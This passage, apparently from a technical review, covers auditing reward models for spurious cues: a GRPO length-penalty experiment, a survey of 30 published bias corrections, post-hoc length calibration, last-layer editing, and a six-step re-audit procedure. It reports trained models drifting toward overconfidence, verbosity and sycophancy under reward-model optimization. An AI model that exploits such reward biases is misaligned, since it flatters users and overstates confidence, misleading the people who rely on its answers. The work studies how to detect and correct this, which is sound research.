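The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit-set scores can still help predict results after optimization. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. The proof applies only when the audit set differs from the starting model's own responses. If the starting model generated the audit set, an auditor who knows β can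 weight each response by e^(r/β) to estimate what training would produce. This works poorly when training favors responses the starting model rarely generates.

A second theorem shows that the auditor can tell the outcomes apart by measuring average quality and every spurious cue in the responses of both trained models. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it is hard to measure true quality and list the right cues.

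### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The researchers also tested a correction during training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in the response, and ran each version with four random seeds. They then asked the trained models 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They also checked the models' general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

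| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user questioned them | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, responses became shorter, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects on confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused them. An auditor who checked only MMLU would have missed them.

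TriviaQA accuracy was lower under the larger penalty. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, at 29% to 52%, but lies below the interval of 53% to 58% without a penalty. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with 15 of the extra points coming from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The reason for the loss of accuracy is less clear. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models tend to score down anyway, but they did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained models' responses.

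The penalty may also have been too strong. Without it, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although a limit of 256 tokens left little room for growth. With the larger penalty, responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment used one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts, so it is unknown how often milder corrections do similar harm.

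### Thirty published corrections

The same researchers reviewed 30 works on correcting bias in reward models or preference training. In five, quality fell after optimization in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better quality after optimization but did not track enough untargeted cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on quality or did not separate it from the effects of other changes.

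None of the 30 met the paper's standard for a successful correction. This demanding standard requires measurements of every spurious cue on a stated list, and a missing measurement is not evidence that a method failed. Three of the researchers also co-wrote *One Bias After Another*, one of the five works with a failure.

### Subtracting a length curve

An auditor may be given a reward model that someone has already corrected. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a correction that needs no retraining. They fit a smooth curve of score against response length, then subtract the curve's value from each response's score. Suppose responses average 2.0 points at about 1,000 characters and 1.4 at about 500. A 1,000-character response that scored 2.3 is corrected to 0.3, and a 500-character response that scored 1.9 is corrected to 0.5, so the shorter response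 now ranks higher.

The method takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed length penalty. Its effect on individual models ranged from −1.0 to +9.2 points. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to train four combinations of language model and reward model, and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates improved in all four.

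The method assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average, so it treats any impact as bias. Applied to the fair Scorer 1 from the earlier example, it would leave a good long answer 0.8 points below an equally good short one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* retested the method with best-of-64 selection on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. Selection compares only responses to the same prompt, however, and there the result was different:

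| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | Correlation within prompts, after | Win rate against the uncorrected model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% |

After the correction, all four newer models scored longer responses lower within a prompt. On the mathematics questions in GSM8K, the correction had the opposite effect and left all five models scoring longer solutions higher. AllenAI's accuracy on these questions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

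Pooling prompts probably explains both results. If questions that call for long answers also receive high scores, the pooled curve is too steep and subtracting it overcorrects. Hard mathematics questions may instead have long solutions with low scores, so the curve slopes downward and subtracting it creates a length bonus. Fitting the curve to differences within prompts should reduce both errors. The correction in *One Bias After Another* similarly compares long and short responses to the same prompt. It moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, and four of them then selected better responses. Most changes in win rate were small under either method.

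### Editing the last layer

Liu and colleagues released BiasReducer in September 2026. It handles seven cues: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of internal features h by weights w and adds up the results. For each cue, BiasReducer finds a direction C in these features that varies with the cue, then reduces the weights along it:

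new w = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

In the data used to fit the edit, setting λ = 1 removes the linear relationship between the score and the method's measure of the cue. For each cue, the method uses the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the cues by their apparent influence on the scores and combines up to four edits, without using data on which responses people preferred.

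Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The 18-point gain is less impressive than it looks because people preferred the shorter response in every pair of that benchmark, so a scorer that always chose the shorter one would get 100%. Such a one-sided test cannot detect overcorrection. For one reward model, the length edit used λ = 1.5, which alone would reverse the original association at half its strength. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it applies to an average over many kinds of pairs.

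Liu and colleagues also tested one edited reward model, built on Mistral 7B, in GRPO training. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the trained models' responses to 100 new prompts:

| Starting model | Reward model used in training | Quality, out of 10 | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
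| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edits reduced verbosity for both starting models without an apparent loss of quality, and best-of-n selection gave similar results with up to 256 candidates. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the two rates, 8% and 4% of 100 responses, differ by only four responses. Claude also judged whether responses showed unsupported confidence, but the paper does not report the results. They would be especially useful because confidence is the cue that rose under the length penalty in the previous experiment. The experiment also did not test factual accuracy separately.

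### Repeating the audit

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing corrections with at least two starting models of different origins. An auditor can do this in six steps:

1. Choose the starting models and several hundred prompts that played no part in the first audit or the correction.
2. Have each starting model write 64 responses to every prompt. Let the original and corrected reward models each choose the best from the same 64, so that only the reward models can cause a difference. If there is no correction to test, compare the reward model's choices with random ones.
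3. Measure the targeted cue in the chosen responses, along with length, formatting, stated confidence, hedging, sycophancy and refusals.
4. Check correctness separately, using answer keys where they exist and new human ratings elsewhere. Include open-ended questions.
5. Repeat the regression and edited-pair tests on the new responses.
6. If the reward model will be used for training, run short training experiments with several seeds and repeat steps 3 to 5 on the trained models' responses.

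The auditor should report results separately for each starting model. To compare correctness, the auditor needs to count only the prompts on which the original and corrected reward models choose different answers. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, there are 20 where only the corrected model chooses a right answer and 45 where only the original does. Accuracy has fallen by 25/500, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about √65/500, or 1.6 percentage points.

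In step 5, a regression on the chosen responses alone will usually understate a length bonus, because all of them have high scores. The auditor should use all 64 candidates or a fresh sample from a trained model. Editing a chosen response is also risky, since it was probably chosen partly because its exact wording happened to score well, and almost any rewrite will lose some of that advantage. Comparing a longer rewrite with a shorter one avoids mistaking this loss for a length effect.

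Human ratings may also become less reliable after training, because the responses vary less in quality. If the variance of rating error stays at 0.3 while the variance of true quality falls from 0.7 to 0.35, reliability drops from 0.70 to 0.54. The false gap that rating error creates then grows from 30% to 46% of the real difference in quality between long and short responses.

Corrections often change the spread of scores too, so the auditor should report the scores' standard deviation before and after correction. If it halves, the developer should also halve β to keep the training runs comparable, except with algorithms such as GRPO that rescale the scores.

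If quality falls, the auditor can repeat the test with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these leads to higher quality than the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried real information about quality, and the developer needs a correction that removes only the undeserved part of its effect.
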